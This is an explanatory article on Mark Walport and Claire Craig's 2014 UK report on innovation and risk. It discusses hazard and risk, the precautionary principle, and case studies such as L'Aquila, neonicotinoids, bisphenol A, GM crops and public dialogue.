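# "Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It": Mark Walport's 2014 report on governing new technology

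## What the report is and what it argues

*Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It* (2014), by Mark Walport and Claire Craig, is a short report on how governments should judge and manage the risks of new technology. Walport was then the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser and head of the Government Office for Science, where Craig was director. They argue that governments should assess particular uses of a technology, count the harm from holding it back as well as the harm from letting it go ahead, and treat precaution as a pause while evidence comes in.

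The Chief Scientific Adviser gives scientific advice to the Prime Minister and Cabinet and is responsible for the quality and use of scientific evidence across government, according to the Government Office for Science's *Annual Report 2014-15*. The adviser also chairs an emergency committee of scientists. Walport gave an example of its work in *Managing risk, not avoiding it*, a speech in Hanover published in October 2014. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, his predecessor John Beddington gathered experts on radiation, plumes and weather within hours. They judged the extra risk to Britons in Tokyo negligible, and the embassy told those Britons to stay. Walport came from medicine and had spent ten years running the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. He took the idea of a themed annual report from Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer.

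The project produced two volumes with the same title. The report itself is a pamphlet of about ten pages and contains all the recommendations. The companion volume, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), is subtitled *Evidence and Case Studies* and has more than 150 pages. It contains twelve chapters by outside experts, four long case studies (synthetic biology, hydraulic fracturing, flooding, and natural disasters and insurance) and 22 short ones. The chapter authors include the economist Nicholas Stern, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the historian Lisa Jardine, who had chaired the UK's fertility regulator. Walport says in his foreword that they give their personal views. A passage in the evidence volume therefore does not necessarily reflect Walport's own position, and an expert whom Walport and Craig cite may not agree with the recommendation they draw.

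### Why innovation and risk

Walport and Craig start by listing what governments care about: the health, wellbeing, security and resilience of citizens, and a strong economy. Innovation serves all of these. Ebola was spreading through West Africa as they wrote, and nobody disputed the need for new treatments and vaccines. To show that innovation helps the economy, they rely on the first chapter of the evidence volume, where Rodney Boyd, Reuben Finighan, Fergus Green and Stern trace many long periods of growth to innovation. Their examples are mass production, cars and electrification in rich countries after the Second World War, and the adoption of existing methods in Japan, South Korea and China. Walport and Craig simplify this history, because the four economists also give some of the credit to post-war recovery and the opening of East Asian economies.

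Almost any innovation can do harm. Boyd and colleagues note that some create new risks, as the drug thalidomide did, while others amplify existing ones, as mortgage-backed securities did in the housing market. Some innovations, such as renewable energy, reduce existing risks.

Walport and Craig consider the subject urgent because governments and publics argue about it badly. In some fields regulation has become so rigid that it stifles growth, and in others nobody is sure who is accountable for what. Technical disputes often hide a disagreement about who benefits and who loses. When governance goes wrong, people miss large benefits or suffer needlessly. In the Hanover speech Walport asked the audience to imagine regulators meeting electricity for the first time in 2014, as something that runs through the walls of a house and can kill. The example is a good illustration of the benefits that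 excessive caution might have prevented, but it is selective, because the same exercise with thalidomide would support caution.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Walport and Craig think much of the bad argument about new technology comes from confusing hazard with risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly that contact would harm them. Risk is the combined result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

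The report uses a kitchen to explain how hazard, exposure and vulnerability differ. A kitchen is full of hazards, such as sharp knives, boiling kettles, the live filaments of a toaster, and bleach. Few people are hurt there, because they keep metal out of the toaster and bleach out of their food. A hazard poses no risk if nobody is exposed to it. Small children are more vulnerable than adults, so parents keep them away from the kettle and manufacturers put safety lids on the bleach. Uncertainty is a separate concept that concerns how confident people are in what they know about the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability.

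An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose two households each keep a bottle of the same bleach, and the risk is the chance that someone in the house needs hospital treatment in a given year after swallowing some.

| Invented figures | Two adults, locked cupboard | One toddler, open shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The same bleach | The same bleach |
| Exposure: yearly chance that someone swallows it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
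| Vulnerability: chance that swallowing it leads to hospital | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Risk: exposure × vulnerability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |

The second household's risk is 500 times the first's, although the hazard is identical. A safety lid that cuts the toddler's exposure tenfold lowers the risk to 1 in 2,000 without any change to the bleach. When the exposure is uncertain, the risk is a range. If the best estimate of the toddler's exposure is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500, the risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

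Walport and Craig call risk a "product" of the three factors but do not multiply them, and their terms overlap. They attribute a child's greater vulnerability partly to a greater likelihood of exposure, which counts exposure twice. In Hanover, Walport showed a picture of a plover sitting in a crocodile's open jaws and said the bird was not exposed to the teeth, which is hard to reconcile with its position. Their practical point still holds. A regulator who bans a substance because it is hazardous, without asking who is exposed to it and how much, has not yet assessed the risk.

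Walport and Craig use Fukushima as their real-world case. They attribute many countries' response to a deep-seated fear of radioactivity, when exposures outside the site were very small. The literary scholar Anthony Carrigan, in a case study for the evidence volume, gives a far darker account, describing systemic negligence over safety and effects that might not be known for decades. The two accounts mostly address different questions, namely how much radiation reached the public and why a plant on a tsunami-prone coast lacked basic protection. A government could accept that the doses were low and still conclude that a badly regulated plant had been a serious risk.

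"Uncertainty" also has a stricter meaning that several of the expert authors use. The American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases without them. Boyd and colleagues place Intel's regular chip improvements near the risk end and basic research on jellyfish at the uncertainty end, since nobody could have expected that research to supply tools for modern biomedicine. Spiegelhalter observes that many scientists ignore this distinction and call a coin flip uncertain, so two experts in the same meeting can mean different things by the word.

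### Absolute and relative risk

Even when people agree on the size of a risk, the way it is expressed can mislead them. Walport and Craig point out that a doubled risk sounds serious, but much less so if it has risen from one in a million to two in a million. The relative risk, the ratio of the new risk to the old, is two. The absolute increase is one in a million, or about 60 extra cases in a country of 60 million people. Spiegelhalter gives the example of regularly eating a bacon sandwich, which raises the lifetime risk of pancreatic cancer by 20 per cent. That increase may not concern someone who likes bacon and knows how low the starting risk is.

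Spiegelhalter uses the earthquake at L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, to show that an honest adviser may need to give relative risks as well as absolute ones. Tremors had been shaking the area for three months when a group of earthquake experts met in the city on 31 March 2009. On the sidelines of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, called the situation favourable on film and agreed that everyone should go and have a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

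The advice was right that the absolute risk was low, but Spiegelhalter argues that it should also have stressed that the relative risk was high. Gulia (2016) likewise notes that the tremors had significantly raised the daily probability of a large earthquake, though increases of this kind are too small to justify an evacuation in a cost-benefit analysis.

Instead of evacuating, L'Aquila's residents could sleep in their cars, as they were used to doing when the ground was active. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm the precaution would prevent, exceeds the burden of taking it. Emptying a city is so expensive that a small probability cannot justify it, but a night in the car is a small burden for a family. Officials weighing an evacuation needed the absolute probability, while a family deciding where to sleep needed to know that the danger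 was well above its usual level.

In October 2012 a judge in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter for negligently playing down the danger, and sentenced each to six years in prison. On 10 November 2014, the month Walport published his report, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, Italy's geophysics institute. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, whose comments had allegedly persuaded people that they were safe indoors (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)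 gives the outcome for all seven).

The first verdict had worried scientific advisers well beyond Italy. Walport asked a group of departmental advisers to find out whether something similar could happen in Britain. Chris Whitty and Marcus Besley summarise the lawyers' answer in the evidence volume. A claim against a scientist who advised professionally, honestly and in good faith would have to meet high legal tests, but a scientist could in theory still be prosecuted for grossly negligent advice.

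### Three guidelines and a rule about uses

Walport and Craig also offer three guidelines for making decisions with imperfect information. One is to consider the consequences of inaction as carefully as those of action. Their example is medicine, where drugs have become so expensive to develop that no market can pay for some treatments for severe but uncommon diseases. The harm caution does to patients who go without treatment is easy to overlook, because regulators get the blame for harms they permit but usually not for benefits they block.

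The next guideline is to compare different ways of reaching the same end and examine the claimed benefits and harms of each. Walport mentioned in Hanover that farmers might use less pesticide if they grew crops genetically modified to resist pests and disease. The benefits and harms of such a crop look different when it is compared with a sprayed field rather than with a farm that has no pests.

The last guideline is to treat science as one lens among several. In Walport's example, ministers deciding on energy have to consider security of supply, sustainability and affordability, and a policy that considers only one of these is unlikely to be sensible. On hydraulic fracturing for shale gas, engineers can answer questions about earth tremors, contaminated water and leaking methane. But many protesters object to fossil fuels, big companies or an industrial site near their homes, and an engineering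 report does not address those objections. Walport deliberately leaves it to elected politicians to decide how to weigh these considerations when they conflict.

Walport and Craig argue that new technologies should be judged case by case. In their view, it makes sense to ask whether nanoparticles of a given composition are a suitable way to monitor a given environmental hazard, or whether people might inhale a particular particle that escapes from a household product, but not whether nanotechnology is good or bad. For genetically modified organisms, the questions are "what gene?", "in what organism?" and "for what purpose?". Walport also gave examples from synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He said that altering a bacterial toxin to make it more dangerous would be a bad use, while most people would see adapting an organism to detect arsenic in soil as a good one.

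The rule follows from the definition of risk. Exposure and vulnerability depend on a specific use, with particular people in a particular place, so "nanotechnology" as such has neither. The rule therefore has little to offer while a technology is too young to have definite uses, a situation that Walport and Craig recognise in one of their five kinds of innovation. It also doesn't meet every objection to a technology that already has definite uses. In the evidence volume, Phil Macnaghten and Susana Carro-Ripalda report on GMFuturos, a Durham University project on GM crops in Mexico, Brazil and India, which found that the main sources of controversy were social, cultural and institutional, and went beyond technical risk. Walport and Craig apply their preference for specifics even to the "Pandora's box" fear that a new technology may endanger the human race, which they treat as a reason to be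 watchful about a very narrow class of risks.

### The calls for action

The recommendations, which Walport and Craig name "calls for action", go to different bodies:

- UK government departments should develop the National Risk Register, the public list of possible civil emergencies, as a basis for deciding what to spend on infrastructure and resilience.
- Whoever leads the analysis of an innovation, in government or outside it, should draw on independent evidence and build the discussion around specific uses, their alternatives, and the costs of inaction as well as action.
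- The UK Research Councils (the public funders of research), the universities and the small academic community that studies risk should together pay for and train more specialists, from undergraduates to future leaders.
- Regulators should adapt faster to new technology, clear away obsolete rules, and answer for what they stop as well as for what they allow. Those who design regulatory systems should consider the whole system of incentives.
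- The European Commission should secure rigorous scientific input when it prepares legislation. European regulators should seek independent advice and encourage public debate.

Walport and Craig also gave their own side the task of working through existing EU networks and choosing partner countries for joint action. They set no deadlines, budgets or measures of success for any of this. The clearest early response came from Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for the research funders, which had begun to develop proposals for coordinating research and communication on risk, according to the Government Office for Science's 2014-15 annual report.

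## Whether precaution should pause, steer or stop a technology

Walport and the experts who disagree with him accept that a government may act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it. They disagree about what it should do in the meantime. It can hold the technology back until there is better evidence, support an alternative because of the uncertainty, or refuse permission permanently. People have invoked the precautionary principle for all three, partly because it has no agreed wording.

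Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The French constitution has since 2005 required public authorities to assess such risks to the environment and to take temporary, proportionate measures. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, officials should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. Spiegelhalter describes a much stricter version, under which nobody should act if there is any possibility of harm. That would rule out every action, because none is guaranteed to be safe.

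### The stop sign and the regulator's incentives

Walport and Craig believe that the precautionary principle has drifted from a "holding position pending further evidence" to "effectively a stop sign". They don't count cases to show this, but there is reason to expect it, because regulators are blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful refusals. If a regulator approves a drug that saves 1,000 patients and kills ten, the ten can be identified and their families can sue, whereas if it refuses the drug, nobody can identify the 1,000 it would have saved. Walport and Craig admit that this problem is very hard to solve. They call for regulators to be held to account for refusals, but describe this as only the best hope. They also blame strict product liability and the fear of lawsuits for making drug companies cautious.

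Dominique Auverlot and colleagues, who contributed a French view to the evidence volume, doubt that the precautionary principle itself is to blame. Nearly ten years after France adopted its constitutional version, the authorities had seldom applied it in law, but politicians cited it more and more, sometimes for decisions made under emotional stress and without the risk assessment that the constitution requires. Auverlot and colleagues blame a growing distrust of scientists and technical progress, and if they are right, rewriting the principle would change little.

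### Spiegelhalter's amber light

Spiegelhalter shares Walport's view of precaution as a pause and sees no need for a separate principle. Caution follows from honest risk assessment, and he treats it as a traffic light at amber, not red. It is one of five principles he proposes for presenting an analysis of risk:

1. Every assessment is provisional and depends on its assumptions.
2. Policymakers should want several assessments, not one.
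3. Analysts should put numbers on uncertainty as far as possible, and explain where the numbers came from and how they are framed.
4. A precautionary approach is a natural holding position when the science is uncertain.
5. The decision-maker must make the judgement and should not expect the analysis to dictate it.

As an example of differing assessments, Spiegelhalter recalls the advice Barack Obama received on whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Some intelligence officers put the chance at 30 or 40 per cent and others at 80 or 90. Some critics thought officials should have merged these into one figure beforehand, but Spiegelhalter replies that this could have withheld important information from the president.

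He also suggests that analysts, and separately the officials who use their work, rate the quality of each analysis with stars:

| Rating | State of understanding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Four stars | The underlying process is fully understood | Good numerical assessments are possible, even if the outcome is not predictable |
| Three stars | Reasonable confidence | Numbers will change, but not enough to justify major shifts in policy |
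| Two stars | New evidence could change the assessment substantially, though no major surprises are likely | Robust decisions, with some precaution and room to adapt |
| One star | Very limited understanding of the process or the possibilities | Resilience to unexpected events |

Experts can make numerical estimates even when the evidence has a low rating. Spiegelhalter gives about two stars to the evidence on plain cigarette packaging, for example. Experts' estimates of its effect on smoking varied widely, but overall they expected a modest benefit.

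Walport's model of precaution is a press conference that John Krebs, then head of the Food Standards Agency, gave in 2000. Krebs said that nobody knew whether BSE, the cattle disease that had infected people through beef, had got into sheep. He explained what the agency was doing to find out, did not advise people to stop eating lamb, and told anyone who was worried to change their diet. Neither the industry nor consumers panicked. But research could plausibly answer Krebs's question. This kind of precaution is harder to apply when nobody knows which test would settle the matter, or when nobody has a reason to pay for it.

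### Stirling's case for steering

*Towards innovation democracy* (Stirling, 2014), the fully referenced version of a chapter in the evidence volume, is mainly about those harder cases. Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, thinks conventional risk assessment covers only one of four kinds of incomplete knowledge. A hypothetical pesticide illustrates how they differ. It brings farmers benefits worth 10 units but does damage worth 100 if it turns out to harm bees.

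- **Risk:** the probabilities are measurable, as in Knight's usage. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the expected value is 10 − (0.2 × 100) = −10, and the regulator should refuse.
- **Uncertainty:** they are not, again as in Knight's usage. If reasonable estimates run from 5 to 30 per cent, the expected value runs from +5 to −20, and the sum no longer decides the matter.
- **Ambiguity:** people disagree about what the outcomes mean or how much they matter. Someone who values the damage at 30 and accepts the 20 per cent gets +4 instead of −10.
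- **Ignorance:** some outcomes have occurred to nobody. If the pesticide also kills soil organisms that no one thought to test, the sum has no term for them.

Stirling classes nanotechnology as a case of uncertainty and the disputes over farming and energy as cases of ambiguity. His examples of ignorance are BSE and the damage to the ozone layer from CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. More research may not help with any of these, since it can reveal new unknowns. On ambiguity, he cites proofs from rational choice theory, including Kenneth Arrow's, that no procedure is guaranteed to combine people's conflicting rankings into one best ranking. A regulator who claims that the science supports only one answer has therefore made a value judgement without admitting it.

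Spiegelhalter could agree with most of this, since his one-star rating allows for ignorance and his fifth principle leaves the judgement to the decision-maker. Stirling goes further by asking which technology society should pursue. A technology can become locked in as people learn to use it, firms invest in it and standards grow up around it. His textbook case is the QWERTY keyboard, laid out to stop typewriters jamming and still used on touchscreens. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the evidence that better layouts lost out. One of Stirling's stronger examples is lead, which companies promoted as a petrol additive over less profitable alcohol-based products, although people knew very early that the alternatives were less harmful.

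On this account, precaution means comparing alternatives early, preferring the more reversible one when they otherwise look equally good, and supporting several of them. It does not automatically require a ban, and holding back one path always favours another. He points out that breeders produced flood-tolerant "scuba rice" by using genetic markers to choose which plants to cross, without inserting a foreign gene. He thinks GM crops often attract investment because firms can patent them or sell the weedkiller they tolerate, rather than because they are the only way to improve a crop.

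This is better advice for a research funder or a minister than for a regulator. A regulator deciding on one application can't choose a portfolio, and the legal test is usually only whether that product is safe. Stirling concedes that diversity has drawbacks and that powerful interests can abuse it by insisting that "we must do everything".

Stirling's list of innovations that went wrong, which includes asbestos, thalidomide, tobacco and leaded petrol, drew most of the press attention. He added that hydraulic fracturing (fracking) was "arguably" a present-day example, because it reinforces dependence on fossil fuels. He was comparing a pattern of hasty commitment, not the size of the danger. Our World's *Fracking Risk Compared to Thalidomide and Asbestos in UK Report* described the risks as "on a par with" those of thalidomide and credited the warning to Walport's report. The Guardian's *Fracking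 could carry unforeseen risks as thalidomide and asbestos did, says report* (Vaughan, 2014) used softer wording and named Stirling as the chapter's author. Walport, in *Response to Guardian article on fracking*, objected that the evidence papers gave their individual authors' views. The Guardian article carried this reply from 16 December, and the paper amended its headlines again three days later.

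### The price of caution

Joyce Tait, who directed a research institute on innovation in the life sciences at the University of Edinburgh, describes in *Bringing it all together* (2014) how regulators add a layer of rules after each new kind of harm. After thalidomide, every new drug had to be tested for birth defects. After organochlorine insecticides damaged wildlife, companies dropped any new pesticide likely to persist in the environment. Products have never been safer as a result, but small firms can no longer afford to bring some of them to market. They sell their ideas to multinationals, which prefer modest improvements to the products they already have. Tait finds it paradoxical that environmental groups that complain about corporate domination helped create the rules that cause it.

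Tait and Stirling both regret that drug companies have neglected new antibiotics, but they explain the neglect differently. Stirling attributes it to low profits, and Tait to business models shaped by regulation. The explanations are compatible, since expensive approval is the greatest deterrent where sales are small. But they suggest different remedies, because cheaper approval would not by itself make a rarely used antibiotic profitable.

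The plant scientist David Baulcombe applies the argument to GM crops in a case study beside Tait's chapter. He objects that the EU presumes that genetic modification is itself hazardous and puts every application through the full process, whatever the new trait. Yet when a conventional breeder crosses two maize plants, each may have several hundred genes that the other lacks, while a GM plant normally gains one or a few. He would use conventional breeding as the benchmark and require extra checks only where a GM trait plausibly adds risk.

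He counts three GM crops approved for cultivation in the EU since 1990, compared with 96 commercial approvals in the United States. The European figure comes from EuropaBio, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The gap is real, but approval counts don't measure lost benefits, because the American total includes many variants of the same few crops and some approved products never sold well.

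Tait says that meeting the regulatory requirements for a new GM variety takes about ten years and costs up to £300 million, but she gives no source. Baulcombe gives $7–14 million, in 2007 prices, for the American process. His source, a 2007 paper by Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, estimated what companies spent on compliance for particular types of GM maize in several producing and importing countries, not only the United States. A 2011 industry survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the entire cost of a new GM trait, from discovery to authorisation, at $136 million, of which about $35 million was regulatory. Tait's figure is far above that total, so it is best set aside. The lower figures still support her main point, because $10 million is more than most small firms or university laboratories can spend on one crop.

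### What missing evidence is worth

Much of the dispute comes down to whether a lack of evidence of harm should count in favour of approval. Stirling replies that it depends on how visible the evidence would be if the harm existed, and how hard anyone has looked. This can be made exact. Take the invented pesticide again, with a 20 per cent chance of harming bees before anyone runs a trial. Suppose a large trial would detect real harm nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to

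(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

The expected value rises to about +8, and the regulator should approve. If a small trial would detect the harm only one time in ten, the same clean result leaves the chance of harm at about 18 per cent and the expected value at about −8, even though "no evidence of harm" would be true of both pesticides.

The dispute is also about who is harmed by regulators' mistakes. If a regulator approves a harmful pesticide, beekeepers and wildlife suffer much of the damage while the manufacturer keeps the early profits. If the regulator blocks a useful crop, farmers and consumers lose. Walport fears that regulators block too many useful products, while Stirling fears that powerful industries cause them to approve too many harmful ones. Both can be right, because they have different products in mind. Asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol spread widely before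 anyone had to prove them safe, and their makers then resisted restrictions. Walport is concerned with new medicines and crops that are still waiting for permission.

### Neonicotinoids

Charles Godfray and Angela McLean describe the weak testing of neonicotinoids, which were introduced in the 1990s and made up about 30 per cent of the world insecticide market by value. Farmers mostly apply them to seeds, and the growing plant carries the chemical into its pollen and nectar. After studies found harm to individual bees, the European Commission banned these seed treatments on flowering crops for an initial two years from December 2013. The most severe effects had appeared at higher doses than bees usually encounter on farms. Large field experiments were needed to show whether ordinary use reduced bee populations, but few existed because the rules for registering an insecticide did not require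 them.

Such trials soon followed. In Sweden, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) compared eight pairs of oilseed rape fields, sowing treated seed in one field of each pair. The treated fields had fewer wild bees, and bumblebee colonies beside them grew less, but the researchers found no clear effect on honeybee colonies. Ben Woodcock and colleagues (2017) ran a larger experiment at 33 sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary, funded mostly by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta. Effects on honeybees varied by country and were sometimes positive, while wild bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. A regulator who tested only honeybees could have found no harm and wrongly assumed other bees were unharmed too.

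In 2018 the EU banned all outdoor use of the three main neonicotinoids. Britain supported the ban, then granted emergency permits for sugar beet in several years after leaving the EU, and refused one in January 2025. The pause did become a stop, but evidence gathered in the meantime justified much of the change. The change also had drawbacks. Godfray and McLean had asked what farmers would do without the chemicals, and many turned to pyrethroid sprays, another type of insecticide. The area of oilseed rape in Britain roughly halved between 2012 and 2020, largely because of a beetle that the seed treatments had controlled, although dry autumns contributed.

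### Bisphenol A

Patrick Miller of the Food Standards Agency criticised precaution using the example of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that passes into food in minute amounts and may interfere with hormones. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority's draft opinion found little health concern for any age group, but some countries were already restricting BPA. Miller argued that acting ahead of the authority undermined risk-based decisions, and that replacements for BPA might be no safer. He also cited the European Commission's view that the precautionary principle is for fundamental gaps in evidence, not for uncertainties that a risk assessment has already covered.

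In January 2015 the European Food Safety Authority set a temporary safe intake for bisphenol A (BPA) of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. In April 2023 it lowered this by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms, mainly because of effects on the immune system in mice. By the new standard, average consumers of every age were taking in too much. Germany's risk assessment institute rejected the calculation and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher, and the European Medicines Agency also disagreed with the method. The European Commission nevertheless banned BPA in most food packaging in December 2024, with transition periods.

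The countries that acted early may have been lucky rather than better informed, and experts still disagree about how much BPA is safe. But Miller's case relied on the claim that the authority's assessment had dealt with the uncertainty, and the revision shows how much remained. Spiegelhalter's rule that every assessment is provisional holds up better. Miller was also right to warn about replacements, and the EU's ban covers several other hazardous bisphenols for that reason.

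### GM and gene-edited crops

For GM crops, the argument favours less precaution, because decades of research and use have turned up no sign that the method itself is dangerous. Walport published his report while the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was examining GM food and the precautionary principle, and he told the committee that Europe might be denying itself technologies that could feed people with less damage to the environment. The Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014) reports that the society's chief executive, Mark Downs, agreed and argued that uncertainty "no longer prevails". Stirling also gave evidence, and the STEPS Centre's *Professor Andy Stirling writes chapter accompanying the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's* summarises his argument that the real question was which of many ways to improve food production deserved support.

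The committee sided mainly with Walport and Baulcombe. Its February 2015 report found the EU's system unfit for purpose and recommended regulating crops by their traits instead of by the method that produced them. From 2015, the EU instead responded to the deadlock by letting member states ban cultivation on grounds that better safety evidence could not address, such as land use or farm policy, provided that those grounds did not contradict the official assessment of environmental risk. More than half of the member states soon did so.

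The law on gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA, has moved closer to Baulcombe's benchmark. In England, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 eased the rules for plants whose changes could have arisen through traditional breeding, and the detailed regulations took effect in November 2025. Developers still need official confirmation that a plant qualifies, and a separate authorisation for food, but shops need not label the food as gene-edited. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt gene-edited plants equivalent to conventional ones, though not those edited to tolerate herbicides. The exemption takes effect two years after the law enters into force, so the old rules still governed these crops in 2026. Both reforms keep crops with genes from unrelated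 species under the stricter rules. The EU's negotiators also argued at length over patents, the issue Stirling had stressed, and agreed to make developers disclose them.

### The innovation principle

Some companies wanted a general counterweight to precaution. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, a business-funded think tank, promoted an "innovation principle", and the heads of 12 large companies asked the EU's leaders to adopt it. The principle would require officials considering precautionary laws to take full account of the effect on innovation as well. EU governments endorsed the idea in 2016. The best argument for it is Walport's point about incentives, since a duty to examine lost benefits gives officials a reason to look for them.

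Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, objected that the forum's backers included chemical, fossil fuel and tobacco companies, and that the innovation principle could weaken rules on products that had done harm. Critics also pointed out that the EU's treaties contain the precautionary principle but no innovation principle. The new principle adds little to officials' formal requirements, because the Commission's 2000 guidance already required them to weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting. Its practical effect depends on what officials count as innovation. If they count only the product whose maker is lobbying them, they will overlook rival products that a restriction might encourage.

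## What public dialogue can settle

Officials who decide which innovations deserve protection are partly making a value judgement, which they cannot settle through research. Walport and Craig say that disputes about risk are also disputes about values, and that conflicts can become disabling when governments ignore this. They call a wider public conversation a democratic necessity. The experts who wrote for them disagree about how early the conversation should start and what it can achieve.

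### Five kinds of innovation

Tim O'Riordan, an environmental scientist at the University of East Anglia, suggested to Walport and Craig a working model that sorts innovations by the kind of dispute they cause.

| Kind | Source of the trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | People accept the benefits but disagree about the costs | Some medical drugs |
| My pain, your gain | The benefits are widespread but the costs are local | Transport, energy or waste infrastructure |
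| Science meets values | People's values clash, usually before the technology has definite uses | Early GM technologies |
| Unanticipated consequences | Problems appear that nobody intended or expected | Many aspects of the World Wide Web |
| New challenges | Existing rules cover the basic technology, but later uses raise new questions | Nanotechnologies |

Walport and Craig think "my pain, your gain" and "science meets values" cause the most heated disputes. To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose a waste store saves ten million households £10 each, but traffic, noise and lower house prices cost 1,000 nearby households £20,000 each. The country gains £100 million and loses £20 million, so the store is worth building. The neighbours still lose, and a more accurate risk assessment won't change that, although £20 million in compensation might.

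Money is less useful when people object to a technology because of their values. A lower failure rate or an offer of payment from the clinic will not change the mind of someone who believes that nobody should alter a human embryo. Values also differ between countries. Walport and Craig say that twentieth-century history and religion partly explain German and Italian antipathy to embryo technologies.

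Some innovations, such as fracking, belong to both kinds, since the protesters Walport described in Hanover objected to fracking on principle as well as for local reasons.

### The case for talking early

O'Riordan sees the same pattern in British disputes over BSE, GM crops, radioactive waste and fracking. Scientists and companies develop an innovation to an advanced stage, and the people who will live with it feel that nobody consulted them. Upstream engagement is meant to prevent this by starting public discussion before anyone has settled how to use the technology. Sciencewise, a government programme, supported 17 public dialogues between 2005 and 2011, on subjects such as nanotechnology, stem cells and forensic DNA.

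O'Riordan is dissatisfied with how officials usually run such exercises. He cites the geographer Jason Chilvers, who found that professional facilitators and articulate participants dominated many of them. People also tire of consultations when they can't tell whether their answers matter. He would rather train small teams of local people to talk with community groups in familiar places, though he admits this might not work and that determined opponents could subvert it.

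Judith Petts, a specialist in environmental risk at the University of Southampton, argues that people often distrust the institutions in charge more than they fear the technology. She links hostility to GM crops in Britain partly to the government's mishandling of BSE. The two risks have no scientific connection, but both involve intensive farming and official assurances that food is safe. Residents who oppose a waste plant may argue about the statistics because an expert-led inquiry gives them little room to say that they distrust the operator or want to keep their view. Officials who answer only the statistical argument do not address these underlying objections.

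Dialogue can also improve the science. Petts mentions the Lake District sheep farmers whose knowledge exposed weaknesses in experts' models after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The government at first expected restrictions on sheep there to last about three weeks, but the last ones in Britain did not end until 2012.

Petts argues that a single consultation cannot repair distrust built up over years. She prefers continually gathering "social intelligence" about how people's views are developing, as the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had recommended. She considers exercises meant to persuade the public that a technology is safe particularly unhelpful.

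### Tait's objection

Tait thinks starting public engagement very early makes agreement harder, though she does not oppose engagement itself. When a technology is remote from daily life, people have no personal interest to weigh, so they judge it by their values or ideology. In a dispute about interests, she argues, officials can usually make progress by providing information, paying compensation and negotiating. In an ideological dispute, opponents treat the information as propaganda, the compensation as bribery and the negotiation as betrayal, and each concession leads to further demands. This contrast is too simple, since some local disputes last for decades, but it explains why a method that works for a dispute over a bypass might fail for one over synthetic biology.

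Tait also worries that if participants know nothing about a technology, the organisers' first description of it may shape what they think. Scientists and their funders expected upstream engagement to make new technologies more acceptable, but she found no evidence that it had. She attributes a fall in funding for some nanotechnology and plant biotechnology to politicians' worries about public opinion, not to evidence of harm.

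One reply to Tait is that public dialogue was never meant to raise acceptance. The think tank Demos, which promoted upstream engagement, wanted it to "expose to public scrutiny the assumptions, values and visions that drive science". Stirling similarly wants the public to help choose the direction of innovation. On this view, a dialogue can succeed even if people reject the technology. This answers Tait's point about acceptance, but not her point that early discussion can harden attitudes. A discussion that leaves people less willing to consider evidence fails by Demos's standard too.

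### GM Nation?

In 2002 the government agreed to sponsor a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. *GM Nation?* took place the following summer, with six regional launch events and then hundreds of local meetings over about six weeks. Anyone could attend, read the briefing material and fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people completed the questionnaire on paper or online, and more than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue, who met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM and then met again.

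Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues evaluated the debate and, according to O'Riordan, judged it sincere but flawed. It was rushed and poorly coordinated with the scientific assessment, and the briefing material was bland and incomplete. Most of the uninterested public stayed away, and antagonism increased. The official science review came out only as the debate was closing, and the results of the government's farm trials followed in October, after the organisers had reported.

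The questionnaires also exaggerated the opposition. A representative survey of 1,363 people that summer found about 36 per cent opposed to GM food, 13 per cent in favour and most of the rest undecided. Suppose, to take an invented response rate, that opponents were five times as likely as everyone else to fill in a form. The share of forms from opponents would then be

(0.36 × 5) ÷ (0.36 × 5 + 0.64) ≈ 74 per cent.

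Collecting more forms would not correct this. The 77 recruited participants are more informative, though too few to represent the country. They became more worried about the risks as they learned more, which fits Tait's prediction, but they also came to see more benefit in some uses, such as medicine.

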